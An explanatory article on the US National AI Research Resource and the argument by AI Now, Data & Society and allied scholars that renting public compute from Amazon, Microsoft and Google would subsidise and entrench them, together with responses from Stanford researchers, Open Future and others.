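# Public compute as a subsidy to Big Tech: the critique by AI Now and allied scholars

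## What is the National AI Research Resource, and who criticised it?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States programme that gives researchers, teachers and students shared access to computing power, data and software for work on artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university science, leads it. Congress ordered a feasibility study in 2020. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024, and in September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to turn the pilot into a lasting service.

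Supporters of the programme want to loosen the hold that a few large companies have on AI research. Since 2021 the AI Now Institute, the research organisation Data & Society and several allied scholars have argued that the programme could instead tighten that hold, because much of the computing power might come from the same companies. They mean the firms that rent out computing power at very large scale, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The critics regard this spending as a subsidy, by which they mean any public money that adds to a dominant firm's sales or reach, even when it pays for a service.

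Their argument contains three claims that are easy to confuse: that public money would go to the cloud companies, that it would entrench them by making them harder for rivals or regulators to challenge, and that the government should spend the money on something else. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a city that buys electricity from a utility pays the utility but does not necessarily make it more dominant.

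### Compute, rented and owned

"Compute" means the chips, software and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. To train a model, developers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. They spread this arithmetic over many graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Around 2010 it became clear that more compute made models much more capable, and developers began to buy it faster. Time, in an article on the launch of the NAIRR pilot, reported that the compute used to train AI systems had doubled about every 20 months since 1950, growing by about half each year, and then began to double every six months, quadrupling each year. Chips became cheaper per calculation, but not fast enough to offset this growth. Researchers at Epoch, a group that tracks trends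 in AI, found that compute costs roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022.

University budgets do not grow like that. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* compares Meta's chip purchases with Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and one of the fastest then open to academics. In January 2024 Meta planned to acquire 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while Summit had about 27,000 of an older Nvidia chip. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta also needed chips to run products for billions of people and Summit was one of several public machines. But AI researchers had to share Summit with researchers from every other field that uses supercomputers.

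A research group that lacks compute can rent it or find an institution that owns some. Renting means choosing a type of chip and paying a cloud company by the hour. The company owns the building, buys the chips and keeps them running, so the group needs no capital and can use a thousand chips one week and none the next. Cloud companies also give away credits, which are vouchers for time on their own machines. A university or government laboratory that owns a machine pays for it upfront, then keeps paying for power, cooling and technicians while the chips age. Its users usually wait in a queue.

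Whether buying or renting a chip is cheaper depends mostly on how much it is used. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $1 an hour to run, or $3 an hour to rent. Owning it saves $2 for every hour of use, so the purchase pays for itself after 30,000 ÷ 2 = 15,000 hours. That takes less than two years if the chip is in constant use, but more than eight if it is used a fifth of the time, and by then it is obsolete. A national machine with a long queue is in use most of the time, unlike one owned by a single laboratory that runs an occasional large experiment.

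Price is only part of the difference. A group that builds its work around one cloud company's storage and software tools will find it slow and expensive to leave, which economists call lock-in. A university that owns its hardware still depends on private suppliers, because it has to buy the chips, and for AI that has mostly meant buying from Nvidia.

"Public compute" is computing power for AI that a government pays for and offers to researchers or others, whether it owns the machines or rents them. The NAIRR allows for both. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), in which the agency sought an operator for the programme, lists on-premises machines and cloud computing among the resources that users might receive.

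### The supporters' case

Supporters of the NAIRR argue that the gap in compute changes what researchers study. Nur Ahmed of the MIT Sloan School of Management told Time that academics made most of the exciting breakthroughs a couple of decades ago and now do more follow-on work. He expected less research on topics such as bias in AI systems, which companies have less reason to study. Time also cited a 2020 paper from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, whose researchers found that AI scientists in the private sector specialise in methods that need a lot of data and compute, and so do less work on ethics or on uses in fields like health.

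Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech project, added in the same article that private companies tend to underfund basic research, and that researchers in universities and the public sector cannot check what industrial researchers report without enough compute. The second point will probably hold up longer, because a group with eight chips cannot repeat an experiment that took thousands, however good its ideas are.

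NSF's *Bridging the resource divide for artificial intelligence research*, which accompanied a 2022 progress report on the programme, made a related argument about people. It linked limited access to limited ideas and perspectives, and warned of systems "prone to systemic biases and inequities". Members of Congress more often worry about secrecy. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors the House bill on the NAIRR, said that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

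The gap between companies and universities is well documented, but there is less evidence for the proposed remedy. Nesta found that companies and universities study different things, which does not establish that academics with more compute would turn to the neglected questions; they might train larger language models. Many of the people arguing for the remedy also work at universities that would benefit. The campaign for the NAIRR began at Stanford, which Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021) named among the institutions that could already afford this research: "the Googles, the Microsofts, the Stanfords". Brookings pointed out that smaller universities are short of experienced faculty and technical staff, a problem that more GPUs cannot solve. A considerable share of the pilot's first awards went to large research universities, which could prepare applications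 quickly.

### From a research cloud to a national plan

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) did the most to bring the idea to the government. In 2019 its co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, were among the first to call for such a resource, according to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. Early in 2020 the institute asked the federal government to create a task force to study a "national research cloud", a close partnership of universities, government and industry. Twenty-two of the country's top 30 computer science universities backed the request. Large technology companies also backed it, the *New York Times* reported that June.

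The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also supported the idea. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended that the government establish the resource. Congress had already passed the National AI Initiative Act in December 2020, as part of the annual defence bill. The Act directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form a Task Force. It used the broader term "research resource" instead of Stanford's "cloud", which left open who would own the machines.

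The Task Force began work in June 2021. Congress had specified twelve experts, four each from government, higher education and private organisations. NSF lists Li and Andrew Moore, then head of Google Cloud's AI business, among the members. Two others, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, came from the institutions that would run the programme five years later. The Task Force asked the public for comments that summer and considered 84 responses. AI Now and Data & Society sent a joint response opposing the plan.

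In January 2023 the Task Force published its final plan and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The plan's four goals were to spur innovation, bring a wider range of people into the field, increase capacity and advance trustworthy AI. According to IEEE Computer Society's *AI R&D* (2025), the Task Force chose NSF as the administrative home. A committee of several agencies would share in decisions, and an organisation outside government would run daily operations. Users could come from universities, non-profit organisations, start-ups and small businesses.

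Only Congress could supply that kind of money. In July 2023 members of both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would write the NAIRR into law. Anna Eshoo, a Democratic sponsor in the House, told Time that "we stuck pretty much to do what the task force recommended." The bill did not pass. The Task Force had also suggested a pilot as a way to begin without full funding. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch one within 90 days, and it opened in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations. The agencies provided time on public supercomputers, and the companies gave credits, software and access to their models. More than 150 research teams applied in the first round, and 35 received awards.

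### Where the programme stands in late 2026

Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years, which would have ended it in January 2026, but it continued past that date and under a new president. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a permanent operating organisation, and NSF invited proposals that September and announced its choice on 1 September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a NAIRR Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, on an award of $35 million over five years. By the time of the announcement, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states with AI resources.

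The award is for coordination. The centre will build a single web portal, train and support users, and deal with the agencies and companies that supply resources. NSF ruled out using the money to buy or operate the hardware that researchers use for their work, or to run competitions to choose suppliers. The centre must therefore rely on machines that others provide. One new source may be a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026 and with which the centre will coordinate. Spread evenly, the award comes to $7 million a year, compared with an average of about $430 million a year in the Task Force's plan. The two sums pay for different things, so the comparison does not measure how far the programme has shrunk.

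NSF's own budget is uncertain. In April 2026 the administration asked for $3.96 billion in discretionary funds for fiscal 2027, less than half the $8.75 billion Congress enacted for 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would also cut AI spending across the agency to $655 million, from $965 million in 2025. At the end of April a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

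The NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. Obernolte and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House in March 2025, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), listed no further action by early September. Four senators introduced a Senate version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), on 29 April. It would have NSF connect researchers to resources "provided by Executive agencies, State governments, or nongovernmental entities", accept in-kind donations, and offer at least some access free of charge. The Senate bill does not authorise a specific sum. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

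The NAIRR also has a loose tie to the Department of Energy, which owns many of the government's largest supercomputers and already helps lead the part of the NAIRR that deals with sensitive data. In November 2025 the administration announced the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy initiative. *Tanvir Ahmed Khan Awarded Genesis Mission Funding* (Kim, 2026) describes its aim as joining supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments at the 17 national laboratories into one platform. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, said that the NAIRR Operations Center is "specifically aligned" with that mission. NSF did not mention Genesis in its announcement of the centre, and the two remain separate programmes.

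### The critics

The NAIRR has met little opposition in Congress. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had advised the Task Force, told Time in 2024 that "there's not really any opposition," and the unanimous committee vote two years later supports his claim. The sharpest objections came from people outside Congress who shared the supporters' worry about corporate control of AI.

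Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. It is now an independent policy institute with a strong interest in the market power of technology companies. The technology scholar danah boyd founded Data & Society, a non-profit research organisation, also in New York, that studies how data and automation affect work, rights and public life.

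Whittaker spent more than a decade at Google and helped to organise the 2018 staff walkout there. Since 2022 she has been president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging service. Amba Kak, a lawyer by training, and Sarah Myers West, a social scientist, went on to lead AI Now together. All three advised the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, on AI from late 2021. Brittany Smith was policy director at Data & Society when it and AI Now wrote to the Task Force.

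In 2023, Jai Vipra, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at AI Now, wrote the institute's study of computing power with West. The same year, David Gray Widder, who trained in software engineering and studies the ethics and politics of how people build AI, wrote a paper with West and Whittaker on "open" AI, meaning AI systems whose developers release some parts, such as the trained model, for others to inspect, reuse or build on. Because these texts share so many authors, they are better read as one developing argument than as independent confirmations of each other.

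## Why did AI Now and Data & Society oppose the plan in 2021?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) sent the Task Force a ten-page letter on 1 October 2021, the last day for comments. Amba Kak, Brittany Smith, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker signed it. Four days later, AI Now published the text with a short summary, *Democratize AI?* (2021).

The Task Force had asked how to build a shared research resource, and the four signatories replied that it should recommend against building one. President Biden had signed an executive order on competition in July, and his administration was accusing a few dominant platforms of extracting monopoly profits. The signatories argued that the government could not reduce those companies' control over AI research by paying them to support it.

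### The argument against renting

Their main argument has four steps:

1. Today's AI depends on computing power, data and money that a handful of technology companies hold.
2. In the short or medium term, no institution separate from those companies could build and run enough computing power for this kind of research.
3. The NAIRR would therefore license its computing power from them.
4. Licensing it would entrench the companies and make it harder to check them through regulation or public pressure.

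They concluded that the government should not pursue shared infrastructure at all.

The first step in the argument comes from *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), an essay that the letter cites as forthcoming. Whittaker argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute concentrated in a few companies, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique, and that these companies therefore had great influence over what academics studied and what the public knew about AI. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished some dissenters. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, she traced the pattern from AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, to the National Security Commission's 2020 call to "democratise" access to AI research. If companies influence universities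 by controlling what researchers need, then giving more researchers access on the companies' terms spreads that influence.

Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from supporters of the NAIRR. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford white paper by Ho, King and colleagues (2021), cites an OpenAI analysis of 15 well-known AI breakthroughs between 2012 and 2018. Companies achieved 11 of them, including all eight from 2015 onwards. OpenAI compiled the list to show the importance of computing power, so the list probably favours organisations that own a lot of it. The white paper also cites an estimate that 82% of the algorithms now in use came from universities and non-profit groups with government funding, which is hard to reconcile with Whittaker's view that new techniques mattered little. But her argument against the NAIRR depends only on the narrower claim that a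 few companies hold the resources for the largest models, which the Stanford group accepted.

The argument depends most on its second step, but the signatories gave little evidence for it. If a public laboratory could supply the machines, the NAIRR would not have to license them and the rest of the argument would fail. The signatories wrote that there was "no scenario in the short or mid-term future" in which separate institutions could do the job. Their one reason was that the companies provide the software tools and working environments for AI research as well as raw computing power.

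Their other evidence was what the plan's supporters wanted. Stanford HAI and the National Security Commission on AI had repeatedly called for "public-private partnerships", which the signatories read as a tacit admission that the companies would supply the infrastructure. They called the commission "very conflicted", because Schmidt, formerly of Google, led it and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission had written that a partnership would avoid the high start-up costs of a government-run data centre. Stanford HAI's John Etchemendy had told the journal *Science* in January 2021 that it would be "a huge mistake" to build something like a supercomputer centre. He expected it to be obsolete within a few years, while the cloud companies spent heavily to keep their machines up to date.

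These statements are good evidence that influential supporters meant to rent, but they do not show that the government had no alternative. The commission thought a public data centre would be expensive and Etchemendy thought it would be unwise, but neither called it impossible. The letter does not estimate what a public machine would cost, how long it would take to build, or how much compute researchers needed. It also does not discuss the large supercomputers the government already owned.

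Whittaker gave another reason in an interview for FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. She said that only the largest companies could afford the hundreds of engineers and operators who maintain such infrastructure and the software that runs on it, and that this was why the CIA rented from Amazon. The example suggests that even a well-funded agency with strong reasons for secrecy finds it hard to match a commercial cloud, although a research machine has to do much less.

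The second step also depends on what counts as "meaningfully separate" from the companies. If it means that someone else owns and runs the data centre, the claim can be checked against existing public machines. If it also means independence from the companies' software, tools and research methods, almost no AI laboratory would qualify, even one with its own hardware. The signatories seem to have meant both. The broader meaning makes their claim more plausible but weakens the third step, because a laboratory can use a company's software without renting its data centre.

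The signatories supported the fourth step mostly by assertion. They called the plan a tacit endorsement of "a massive investment in large tech companies", and Whittaker told FedScoop that it was "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". They expected the plan to cost hundreds of millions of dollars but did not compare that with what the companies already earned. They also pointed to the companies' vocal support for the plan, which VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) had reported.

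Amazon Web Services provided better evidence in its own comment to the Task Force, published in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). It urged the Task Force to prioritize cloud access and suggested that companies could contribute credits. It also recommended its own training courses for researchers and students, and its ready-made AI services for the NAIRR's software. A company that teaches researchers to use its products could gain more from the NAIRR than the sales alone.

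### Objections that do not depend on renting

If the government owned every machine, it would no longer pay cloud companies for computing time, but most of the letter's other four objections would still apply.

The signatories first asked the Task Force to address evidence that large-scale AI does harm. They cited a July 2021 letter in which civil rights and technology groups described discrimination in housing, financial services and hiring, and complained that the Task Force lacked civil rights representatives. They added that large language models learn prejudices from text on websites such as Reddit, and that training them uses a lot of energy. They said the technology industry's carbon footprint was about as large as aviation's and attributed 45% of it to data centres. A model trained on a public supercomputer could learn the same prejudices and use as much electricity.

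People who accept this evidence can still disagree about what to do. Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton told the Task Force that companies were selling AI that could not work as promised, such as software marketed as able to judge job candidates from short videos. They supported the NAIRR because independent researchers often could not afford the computing power to test such claims. The AI Now group wanted the public to decide first whether it wanted these systems at all. The Princeton group has the better case where the systems are already in use, because someone has to test them while the public decides. But its case assumes that the NAIRR would reserve computing time for such tests instead of using nearly all of it to build more models.

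The signatories also objected that the Task Force defined AI research too narrowly, treating it as technical work and the most computationally demanding projects as the most advanced. Lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups had made major contributions to understanding how AI affects people, often without large computers, so a publicly owned supercomputer would do no more for them than a rented one.

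The NAIRR would probably offer researchers government data along with compute, and the signatories also warned that even anonymised data raised privacy and security concerns. Researchers were developing better protections, including differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to results that they reveal little about any one person. But the signatories saw a large gap between theory and practice, and found no working precedent abroad. They also feared that a company could take a model built for academic research and use it for something else without telling anyone. Public ownership might make it easier to control who sees the data, but it would not stop a company from reusing a model after its release.

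The signatories' last objection was to what they called the "tech cold war" narrative, in which the United States must build ever-larger AI systems to stay ahead of China. They argued that this narrative makes any attempt to regulate the largest American companies look like an attack on the national interest, and that it suits technology executives and defence contractors. A government could also use it to justify building its own supercomputer, but the charge of self-interest would be weaker if the cloud companies were not selling the computing time. This is the weakest of the five objections, since a programme can be worth having even if some of its supporters give bad reasons for it.

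The signatories objected both to the cloud companies' role and to making large-scale computing the centre of public AI research, so a publicly owned supercomputer would not have satisfied them.

### Two requests and a different budget

Because of their first objection, the signatories of the letter asked the Task Force to recommend against shared research infrastructure altogether. Because of their privacy objection, they also asked it to recommend a pause until the government had solved the problems with data. Better safeguards could end the pause, but they would not resolve the first objection, because the government would still be paying the cloud companies.

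FedScoop reported that the groups wanted the Task Force to pause until it had explored other investments and put controls on government data, which made their position sound more conditional than it was. Some of this confusion comes from the letter, which repeatedly asks the Task Force to "reconsider" the plan but also describes the safeguards the NAIRR would need if it went ahead. In the FedScoop article, Whittaker also made a much broader call to pause the rapid development of AI while the public built ways to oversee it.

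The signatories also proposed other uses for the money. They wanted NSF to expand its National AI Research Institutes, in which it had already invested $220 million, and to fund neglected fields. They called for scholarships for underrepresented students and more money for sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it. They proposed fellowships to place sociotechnical scholars in federal agencies, and public forums where the communities most harmed by AI could influence its design and use.

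They asked NSF to stop letting companies jointly fund the institutes. Whittaker's essay criticised a similar arrangement, NSF's partnership with Amazon on AI fairness research. Amazon Web Services presented that partnership to the Task Force as a sign of its commitment to responsible research.

The signatories did not estimate what these proposals would cost or compare their benefits with those of more compute. Fellowships in agencies could bring in people who understand the systems the government buys, which a research cloud would not do directly. But none of the proposals would give academics the machines to repeat a company's experiment, so the supporters' main complaint would remain.

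### How others responded

Some other commenters shared AI Now's concerns, though they were writing to the same deadline and not replying to it. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a mistake to assume that investment in AI is inherently beneficial. Maria Patterson, who wrote as an individual, warned that reliance on paid cloud services could put small institutions at a disadvantage and lead to lock-in. She did not want to abandon the NAIRR, but proposed that it should not rely on private companies for any core service that open-source software could not exactly replace. Her rule deals with dependence more directly than the letter does, because it would apply whatever the Task Force decided about who should own the machines. Consumer Reports (2021) welcomed the project but asked for public disclosure of all its partnerships.

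The Stanford group had probably heard the entrenchment argument before the letter was written, because Smith and people from AI Now attended a workshop on the group's white paper in August 2021. In the published version, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the resource might strengthen the large technology companies, and said that such criticisms had led them to consider public ownership seriously. They recommended that the government pay for commercial cloud services at first and pilot publicly owned machines, but conceded that the resource would not by itself break up the concentration of power in the industry. Stanford HAI, which commissioned the paper, disclosed receiving money and cloud computing from several companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Etchemendy reviewed the full draft, so his remark to *Science* was already a poor guide to what the institute's researchers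 would propose.

The same four authors answered "Big Tech skeptics", without naming AI Now, in an opinion piece in The Hill, *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* They replied "We're already there" to the worry that private companies would come to dominate AI research, and argued that power would become still more concentrated without a research cloud. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants the government to do nothing, but the AI Now group wanted it to spend the money elsewhere.

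Ho and his co-authors agreed that the government could not build a public system "overnight", and so accepted the second step of the critics' argument for the short term. They disagreed about the longer term because the government had long experience of building powerful computers. They also said many universities had found commercial cloud services to be three to eight times as expensive as their own systems. Russell Wald, one of the four, later told Stanford HAI that federal computing was about seven times cheaper than commercial credits when in continuous use. If that is right, the government had a strong financial reason to own machines, which the signatories had not considered.

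The NAIRR Task Force (2022) listed the AI Now letter among the responses in its interim report that May, but it adopted neither request. It recommended a mix of publicly hosted and commercial computing, and the report's executive summary does not discuss whether buying from the cloud companies would strengthen them. The Task Force went further on privacy and ethics, proposing an ethics review of all research and resources, required training for users, and tiered access to any sensitive data. Its members had consulted Kate Crawford, and danah boyd had spoken at a public meeting on privacy and civil rights in December 2021. The Task Force also cited two earlier AI Now reports, one led by Whittaker, to support its case for opening AI research to a wider range of people.

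## How could public or open AI strengthen the cloud companies?

The 2021 letter asserted that renting from the cloud companies would entrench them, but barely explained how. In 2023, people from AI Now, joined on one paper by Widder and Whittaker, explained much of this. They described four ways a few companies could gain from more spending on AI or wider access to it: scarce hardware, software that is hard to switch away from, political protection and free models that still need data centres.

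### Scarce chips and software lock-in

In September 2023 Vipra and West, in *Computational Power and AI*, traced the supply of compute from chip design to the data centre and found that a few firms controlled each stage. Nvidia designed the best AI chips, and its rivals were at least a year behind. Only the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) could make Nvidia's top chip, the H100. Amazon had 32% of cloud sales in the first quarter of 2023, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%. Those shares cover every kind of cloud service and are more than three years old, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI compute now. Even then, buyers had an alternative in Oracle, which had 5% of sales and was winning AI start-ups by being cheaper and faster.

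The large cloud companies also used compute to gain influence over AI developers. They offered young AI firms deep discounts or investment in return for shares or a promise of business. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, became its exclusive cloud provider and gained the sole right to sell other cloud customers access to OpenAI's models. Google put $300 million into Anthropic for about 10% of the company, and Amazon later agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Each deal gave the cloud company a large customer and a stake in a possible rival. Companies that donate credits to the NAIRR may win future customers, but they get no shares.

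Nvidia's dominance depends on its software as well as its chips. Programmers use its proprietary system, CUDA, to run general calculations on its GPUs, and they have built a large collection of ready-made code on top of it. A laboratory that buys another company's chips has to adapt that code, which may then run slowly. Vipra and West expected switching to remain at least moderately expensive even after rivals produced comparable software. A government that fills its own supercomputer with Nvidia chips would therefore still train researchers to depend on CUDA.

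The dominant firms have different interests, however. Nvidia worried that the largest cloud companies would design their own chips, so it gave smaller ones, such as CoreWeave, early access to the H100. Microsoft then signed a deal to rent chips from CoreWeave that could be worth billions of dollars. Public money that helps Nvidia may therefore do little for Amazon, so the term "Big Tech" is too broad to identify who gains.

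### Who keeps a subsidy when supply is short?

Vipra and West concluded from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that subsidies can make a market more concentrated "if not carefully calibrated", because the leading firms are in the best position to collect them. The act provided $52.7 billion for American chip research, manufacturing and training, along with a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing. TSMC, which already earned roughly 70% to 80% of the revenue from the most advanced chips, planned a $40 billion plant in Arizona, but it would still have to send the finished chips to Taiwan for packaging.

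How much a subsidy for computing benefits cloud companies depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose cloud companies have 100,000 hours of chip time to sell to universities, which have $300,000 to spend, so an hour costs $3. The government then gives the universities another $300,000. If the companies cannot get more chips, the universities bid the price up to $6 and end up with the same 100,000 hours, while the companies keep the whole subsidy. If the companies can easily supply more time at $3 an hour, the universities get 200,000 hours.

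In 2023 the market was closer to the first case, with Microsoft reportedly rationing chips among its own teams. But the NAIRR would have been a small buyer. The Task Force's $2.6 billion plan was about 7% of the $35 billion Amazon planned to invest in data centres in Virginia alone. Vipra and West cited the Amazon figure to show that governments could not match the industry's spending. It also counts against the subsidy argument, since a programme too small to compete with the cloud companies is probably too small to make them much more dominant by buying from them.

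The CHIPS Act is an imperfect comparison for other reasons. Its main purpose was to bring chip production to the United States, and a large TSMC plant in Arizona serves that purpose. It also helped companies build factories they would keep, whereas a research programme that rents chips pays for computing time that researchers use up.

Vipra and West made a more modest claim about the NAIRR that is easier to defend, which is that access to computing infrastructure would not by itself change the conditions that had concentrated the market. That makes public compute a poor competition policy, but it does not mean that it harms competition.

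### Rivalry with China

The 2021 letter had criticized the "tech cold war" narrative, and AI Now developed the point in its 2023 annual report, *Confronting tech power*. In it, Kak and West (2023) argued that rivalry with China gives officials a reason to fund AI companies and a reason not to regulate them. The institute also published the chapter containing this argument separately, as *US-China AI Race* (AI Now Institute, 2023).

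The critics had good evidence that companies use the race with China to resist regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which described American technology companies as a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper that presented competition bills in the House as threats to national security. Twelve former security officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the large technology companies. Companies made the same argument against privacy rules. Zuckerberg said that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors".

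Kak and West replied that China had a growing body of data protection law and had taken action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, so it was not the unregulated country these arguments implied.

Kak and West pointed out that the National Security Commission on AI had called the concentration of the American industry a threat to competitiveness. The commission still recommended blending public and private resources, and the NAIRR's designers cited its report. Kak and West thought the concern about concentration had become "superficial" by the time it reached legislation, which increased research spending without reducing dependence on the large companies' data or compute.

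There is less evidence that the China argument protects these companies. Kak and West quoted President Biden's 2021 order on competition, which rejected domestic monopoly as an answer to foreign monopoly. Technology companies could invoke China even if the NAIRR did not exist. The programme might add some protection if officials who rely on a company's donated credits became reluctant to support action against it, but the chapter does not document this happening.

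### What a released model leaves out

Some people who want more competition look to "open" AI because a model's maker loses some control if anyone can download a good model. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argued that this hope comes from ordinary software, where it was more realistic. A programmer can copy an open-source program, change it and run it on a laptop. A trained AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers its developers adjusted during training. People who download the weights avoid the cost of training, but they would need similar compute, data and labour to build a comparable model from scratch.

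Running a model also requires chips, because it performs many calculations for every answer, a process known as inference. Widder and colleagues cited a rough estimate that a week of running ChatGPT cost more than training GPT-4, the model behind it. Even small models can become expensive once the public uses them. Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca that could run on a laptop, then took down their public demonstration because of its cost and its false answers.

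Developers can adapt a released model to a particular task, which is much cheaper than training a new one. But the original maker chose the model's data and design, and it can benefit from the improvements others make. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, a Google engineer wrote in an internal memo that Meta was the clear winner, because outsiders were improving its technology for free.

The paper makes a similar argument about frameworks, the free toolkits that developers use to build models. Google created TensorFlow to work easily with its own AI chips, which it rents out through its cloud, so researchers who learn TensorFlow find it convenient to become Google's customers. Meta created PyTorch, and Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that its popularity made it easier to build outsiders' work into Meta's products.

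This is a plausible account of why companies give software away, but frameworks seem to be a weaker form of lock-in than CUDA. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, two years before Meta released PyTorch, but by 2022 most academic AI papers used PyTorch. PyTorch also runs on many kinds of chip, and Meta had no cloud business to steer its users toward.

Widder and colleagues said much less about public compute than later summaries of their work might suggest. In the main text, they write that even the most open projects usually lease compute from large technology companies. In a footnote, they add that this is generally true of publicly funded infrastructure too, with France's Jean Zay supercomputer as a rare exception. For that general claim they cite the 2021 letter, which predicted how one American programme would work and did not survey public computing elsewhere.

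They also took no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad overall. They accepted that it helps outsiders inspect and reuse models, but objected to the claim that it could spread power by itself. In their conclusion they called for alternatives to "corporate-dominated infrastructure", a position more welcoming to public ownership than the letter West and Whittaker had signed two years earlier. Nature published a revised version in November 2024 as *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, in which Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) again complained that imprecise claims about openness draw attention away from the industry's concentration.

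### Regulating the companies instead

Vipra and West preferred to act on market power directly. Their main proposals were these:

| Remedy | What would change |
|---|---|
| Structural separation | One company could not both run a cloud and develop AI models, or both run a cloud and design chips. |
| Interoperability | Developers could move more easily between chips and providers, without depending on one company's software. |
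| Nondiscrimination duties | Cloud companies would have to treat all customers equally, including those that compete with them. |
| Merger control | Regulators would scrutinise purchases of AI firms by large technology companies and by suppliers such as Nvidia. |
| Limits on data use | Companies could not collect more sensitive data than they need, or reuse consumers' data to train models. |

Some of these had precedents. Nvidia abandoned its planned purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, after the Federal Trade Commission opposed it partly because of the likely effect on innovation in AI chips.

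These measures would reach far more of the market than a research programme could. But they would not give universities any chips, and structural separation might have a serious drawback. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on money and compute from cloud companies for much of their early growth. A strict ban on such ties could have left Google, which had its own data centres and models, with fewer challengers. The effect would depend largely on whether the rule also forced Google to split.

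Requiring interoperability and equal treatment is less drastic, and the government could do it through its public compute contracts without waiting for a new competition law. Vipra and West noted that the 2023 version of the CREATE AI Act did not require the NAIRR to work across several companies' clouds. With such a requirement, a government could rent compute and reduce lock-in at the same time, so it would have less need to choose between regulation and research infrastructure than it appeared in 2021.

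### The case for making open AI public

Open Future, a European think tank that supports the digital commons, replied to the paper on openness within a month in *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023). It later invited the authors to discuss their work. In its account of that conversation, *AI and the Commons* (2024), Open Future agreed with their diagnosis but thought openness was worth preserving, because it can both challenge and enable the concentration of power. For example, a free model might let a small company compete with the model's maker and also bring more customers to the cloud that hosts it.

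Open Future therefore wanted the European Union to fund trusted public datasets and computing infrastructure for open-source AI research. It accepted most of what Widder and his co-authors said and drew a conclusion that AI Now had resisted in 2021. If openness fails because only large companies can afford the compute, public compute is an obvious remedy.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) developed this into a fuller proposal in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They called released weights "inert" without the compute, software and staff to run them. They argued that governments should pay for inference and the later stages of training as well as for building new models, and that accountable public institutions should host the results. One existing example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated compute from several countries and offers free access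 to public models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

They also gave evidence against the claim that public infrastructure usually means a contract with a cloud company. LAION, a non-profit group, trained its openCLIP models on public supercomputers in Europe. The models, which connect images with text, have had more than 60 million downloads. In January 2026 LAION's audio model, CLAP, had 14 million downloads a month, compared with 6 million for one of Meta's popular LLaMA models. These are specialised models and downloads are a crude measure, but the figures are some evidence that public machines can support widely used AI. One of the paper's authors works for both LAION and the German centre that houses one of the machines, so he has an interest in the comparison.

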